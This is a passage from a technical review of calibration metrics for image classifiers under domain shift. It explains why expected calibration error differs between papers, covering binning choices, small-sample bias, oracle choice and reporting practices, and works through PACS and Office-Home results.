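Training from scratch avoids the overlap, but the networks learn too little. Teterwak and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained this way reached only 36.3% accuracy on PACS and 17.2% on Office-Home, so its calibration would be a poor guide to that of networks people use. They also mention a 2024 proposal, by a different Yu and colleagues, to pre-train on images without labels. This keeps the labels of the target classes out of pre-training, but the drawings remain in the data. In Naganuma and colleagues' tests, ViTs pre-trained without labels had lower accuracy and higher ECE on new domains than ViTs of the same size with supervised pre-training.

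## Why scores from different papers disagree

The same method can have very different scores on the same dataset. Nearest-cluster calibration gives each image the temperature of the most similar group of calibration images. On Office-Home, Gong and colleagues measured an average ECE of 6.98% for this method, while Choi and colleagues measured 9.81%. The scores differ even though both teams used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and averaged over the same four target domains.

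### Tracing a difference of 2.8 points

One possible cause is how each team divided the domains. Gong and colleagues trained on one domain and calibrated on two others, while Choi and colleagues trained and calibrated on the same three. Gong and colleagues also ran a test with three source domains, so we can check this explanation. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Target | Gong and colleagues, one source and two calibration domains | Gong and colleagues, three source domains | Choi and colleagues, three source domains |
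|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 11.43 | 16.01 | 16.46 |
| Art | 4.90 | 5.64 | 11.51 |
| Product | 5.10 | 2.80 | 5.47 |
| Real-world | 6.49 | 3.35 | 5.79 |
| Average | 6.98 | 6.95 | 9.81 |

The first two averages are almost equal, so the division of domains explains almost none of the difference between the papers. It affects individual targets, but smaller changes on the others happen to offset a rise of 4.6 points on clipart. Nearly all of the difference between the papers remains when both teams use three source domains, and it is largest on art.

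Gong and colleagues don't name the calibration method behind the middle column. This probably matters little, because the source-only, cluster and per-image methods differed by only about half a point when Choi and colleagues compared them using three source domains.

The published figures isolate the effect of keeping calibration domains out of training. Using the same classifiers and a single temperature, Gong and colleagues got an average ECE of 10.45% when they fitted the temperature on the source domain and 6.80% when they fitted it on two other domains. The effect of the number of source domains is harder to isolate, because going from one to three also raised accuracy from 51.55% to 63.35% and changed the images available for calibration.

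The remaining difference could come from the training settings, the split of images within each domain, the number of bins or the accuracy of the networks. We can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes. Gong and colleagues hold back 20% of each domain and don't state their number of bins. Choi and colleagues take their split from earlier work, use ten bins and report accuracy only for PACS. If their networks were less accurate on art, that could explain much of the difference there.

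Chance is a less likely explanation. The 95% interval for Choi and colleagues' average over five runs is only ±0.16 points, and Gong and colleagues' results varied by less than a point between samples of test images. However, Gong and colleagues didn't measure how much their results would change if they retrained the networks.

Training settings may also explain why Dong and colleagues' uncalibrated ResNet-50 had a far higher ECE on PACS photos than Choi and colleagues' ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues trained their network for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. If they started from random weights, it was probably much less accurate, since Teterwak and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached only 36.3% accuracy on PACS when trained from scratch.

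### Improvement ratios from one set of networks

The improvement ratio, the share of the gap between source-only and oracle calibration that a method closes, adjusts for different starting points. Choi and colleagues don't report it, but their averages contain everything needed to calculate it. For their own method, CTS, on PACS it is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{9.06-4.31}{9.06-3.60} = \frac{4.75}{5.46} = 0.87$$

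The same calculation gives the other values:

| Calibration | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTS | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Noisy images | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Temperature per image | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Nearest cluster | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Regression | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

These ratios are less precise than they look. If we hold the other two figures fixed, the 95% interval for CTS's ECE gives ratios from 0.70 to 1.04 on PACS and from 0.05 to 0.36 on VLCS.

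The ratio doesn't adjust for the data a method is allowed to use. On Office-Home, nearest-cluster calibration has a ratio of 0.53 in Gong and colleagues' main experiment, where it had labelled images from extra domains, and zero here, where it didn't.

The ratio also inherits any fault of its oracle. On PACS photos, source-only calibration had an ECE of 1.01%, slightly better than the oracle's 1.15%, so the gap is negative. CTS raised the ECE to 8.59%, and its ratio is

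$$\frac{1.01-8.59}{1.01-1.15} = \frac{-7.58}{-0.14} \approx 54$$

A reader who saw only this number would think CTS had done extremely well. On the other three PACS targets, CTS has ratios above one because its ECE was lower than the oracle's. The overall value of 0.87 is less extreme because it uses averages over all four targets, but its scale still depends on the same oracle.

Papers also use different oracles. Choi and colleagues' oracle fits a temperature by minimising the NLL, while Dong and colleagues' minimises a smooth version of the ECE. On PACS, Dong and colleagues' Expectation Consistency Loss has a ratio of 0.78 with a ResNet-50, which looks worse than CTS's 0.87. With an ECE of zero in place of both oracles, the ratio is 0.70 for the Expectation Consistency Loss and 0.52 for CTS. The order depends on the oracle, so the ratios don't show which method is better.

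### The number of bins

Suppose a network gives 100 images a confidence of 0.82 and is right on 92 of them, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.88 and is right on 78. With ten equal bins, all 200 images fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is 10%.

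Choi and colleagues compute the ECE with ten bins, Zhang and colleagues with 15, and Yu and colleagues with 20. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The same predictions therefore score at least as high with 20 bins as with ten. Moving from ten bins to 15 can raise or lower the score, because the bin edges don't line up.

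At the other extreme, a single bin reduces the ECE to the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, as Gong and colleagues point out.

### Upward bias in small samples

More bins also leave fewer images in each, which increases the effect of chance. Chance raises the ECE even of a perfectly calibrated network, because the absolute gaps in the bins can't cancel. If bin m contains n_m of the n test images and has confidence p_m, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated network is approximately

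$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx 0.8\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}$$

When M bins between 0 and 1 hold equal numbers of images, this simplifies to about 0.31 times the square root of M/n. The table shows the resulting ECE for a perfectly calibrated network:

| Test images | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (about 30% of a VLCS domain, the usual test set) | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
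| 1,500 (Gong and colleagues' samples from Office-Home) | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 (their samples from DomainNet) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

ECE's bias is smaller for a confident network that is nearly always right, because accuracy close to 100% varies less by chance. But Gong and colleagues' classifiers were right on only about half the Office-Home images, so their confidence after calibration was probably spread widely. Their oracle's ECE of 3.94% may therefore overstate its calibration error.

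Chance matters less when the true gap is large, because it then increases the measured gap in some bins and reduces it in others. The bias therefore mostly raises low scores, which makes good methods harder to tell apart. It doesn't explain why the two scores for nearest-cluster calibration differ. Gong and colleagues used samples smaller than any Office-Home domain, which would tend to raise their ECE, but their score is the lower of the two.

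The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated network falls to 1% only with about 9,800 images for ten bins, or 14,700 for 15. No domain in PACS, VLCS, Office-Home or Digits-DG has that many. Dong and colleagues give the same general relation, in which the number of images needed is proportional to the number of bins and inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error.

To estimate the bias for a particular network, one can keep its probabilities for the test images, draw a new label for each image from those probabilities, and recompute the ECE. The average over many draws is the score that a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would get.

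### A low ECE from an inaccurate network

Naganuma and colleagues warn that networks that have failed to learn can still have a low ECE, and advise comparing ECE mainly among accurate networks. The example here uses two networks with seven classes, as in PACS. Each network assigns its predicted class the same confidence on every image and divides the remaining probability equally among the other six. The last row is for a guess that gives every class the same probability.

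| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30% | 32% | 2% | 1.87 | 0.83 |
| Network B | 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Equal probabilities | 14% | 14% | 0% | 1.95 | 0.86 |

(The last row assumes that all classes are equally common.) Network A has a lower ECE than network B but is barely better than the guess. The NLL and the Brier score both show this because they also depend on how much probability a network assigns to the true class.

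Similarly, training on three domains instead of one raised both accuracy and ECE in Gong and colleagues' results on clipart. Someone who looked only at the ECE would choose the less accurate classifier.

### Measures that repair some of these faults

Adaptive-bin error puts the same number of images in each bin:

$$\mathrm{AdaECE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

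Suppose a network has a confidence above 0.9 on 90% of its images. Ten bins of equal width put all of those images into one bin, where overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. Ten bins with equal numbers of images spread them over nine bins, and no bin is left with only a few images. But the measured calibration error still depends on the number of bins, and random variation in the sample still raises it.

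Two different measures have similar names. Naganuma and colleagues define the one that Nixon and colleagues proposed in 2019, which sorts the images separately by each class's probability and averages the errors over the classes. Most classes have a probability near zero on most images, so this average shrinks as the number of classes grows. With DomainNet's 345 classes, it can't exceed 0.6%. It isn't comparable with the adaptive ECE that Penso reports, which uses only the confidence in the predicted class.

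Class-wise error checks the probability of every class, not only the predicted one. For class k, it sorts the images into bins by their probability for that class. It then compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of images that belong to the class:

$$E_k = \sum_{m} \frac{n_{m,k}}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_{m,k}-f_{m,k}\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{CwECE} = \frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{K}$$

Here E_k is the error for class k, n_{m,k} is the number of images in bin m for that class, p̄_{m,k} is their mean probability for the class, and f_{m,k} is the share of them that belong to it.

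Class-wise calibration error exposes errors that favour one class. In the earlier Camelyon17 example, a new stain made the tumour probability 10 percentage points too high on all patches, and the ECE was zero but the class-wise error was 10%. With K classes, the class-wise measure needs K times as many bins, so chance has a larger effect when classes have few images.

Papers may also scale class-wise calibration error differently. Dong and colleagues report 12.7% for an uncalibrated network on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 classes. Each class's error is at most its mean predicted probability plus its share of the images. These limits add up to 2 across all classes, so the average over classes can't exceed 0.2%. Dong and colleagues must have scaled the error some other way.

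Dong and colleagues also use a measure that Popordanoska and colleagues published in 2022. It compares the whole list of class probabilities with the true labels and replaces the bins with smooth weights that depend on how similar two lists of probabilities are. Researchers then have to choose how quickly the weights fall as the lists become less similar, instead of how many bins to use.

The Brier score uses no bins at all:

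$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{i,k}-y_{i,k})^2$$

Here p_{i,k} is the probability of class k for image i, and y_{i,k} is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Because the score is an average of one loss per image, small samples make it noisier but don't raise it on average. No other probabilities give a better expected score than the true ones.

The Brier score's weakness is that it combines calibration with accuracy, so an overconfident network can have a better score than a calibrated one if it is accurate enough. This matters less when comparing temperatures for the same network, because they don't change its predicted classes. Reporting both the Brier score and the ECE shows whether a better-calibrated network is also useful.

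The apparent size of an improvement can depend on the measure used. Gong and colleagues also report calibration gain, which measures the improvement over no calibration. Averaged over their 12 Office-Home combinations, the gain was −0.60% for source-only calibration, 0.63% for their ensemble and 1.06% for the oracle. By this measure, the ensemble closes 74% of the gap between source-only calibration and the oracle, compared with 60% when measured by ECE. From art to clipart, the ensemble raised the ECE from 11.84% to 12.53%, but its calibration gain was close to zero.

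### What a paper needs to report

The three studies compared at the start of this section leave out different details:

| | Gong and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for training and calibration | One source domain and two calibration domains in the main Office-Home test | Three source domains | Three source domains and unlabelled target images on PACS |
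| Accuracy on the target | For each Office-Home target | PACS average | Only the change from the uncalibrated network |
| ECE for each target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bins | Equal width, number not stated | 10 of equal width | 15 in the reliability diagrams |
| Repeats | 1,000 samples of test images | 5 runs | 10 runs |

When describing a split, researchers should report which domains they used for training, calibration and testing, and how many images each part contained. If some images are related, such as those from the same slide, researchers should also report whether they appear in more than one part.

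Papers should list accuracy and ECE for every target domain. An average can hide the fact that a method makes results worse on an easy target, as CTS does on photos, and a network with low ECE may just be inaccurate and have low confidence.

For the ECE itself, readers need to know the number and type of bins and the number of test images. Publishing the predicted probabilities and true labels would be even better, because anyone could then recompute the ECE with other bins or calculate another measure. For one network tested on all of Office-Home, that is about a million probabilities.

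Repeats should include retraining the network with different random seeds, especially on Camelyon17, where accuracy differs widely between seeds. Papers should report the spread of both ECE and accuracy.

A paper should state every use of target data, including any use in choosing settings. Dong and colleagues tried different weights for their calibration loss and compared the results on MNIST and PACS photos, which are also target domains in their main experiments. If they chose the final weight from that comparison, labels from those two domains influenced the reported scores, even though the method trains only on unlabelled target images.
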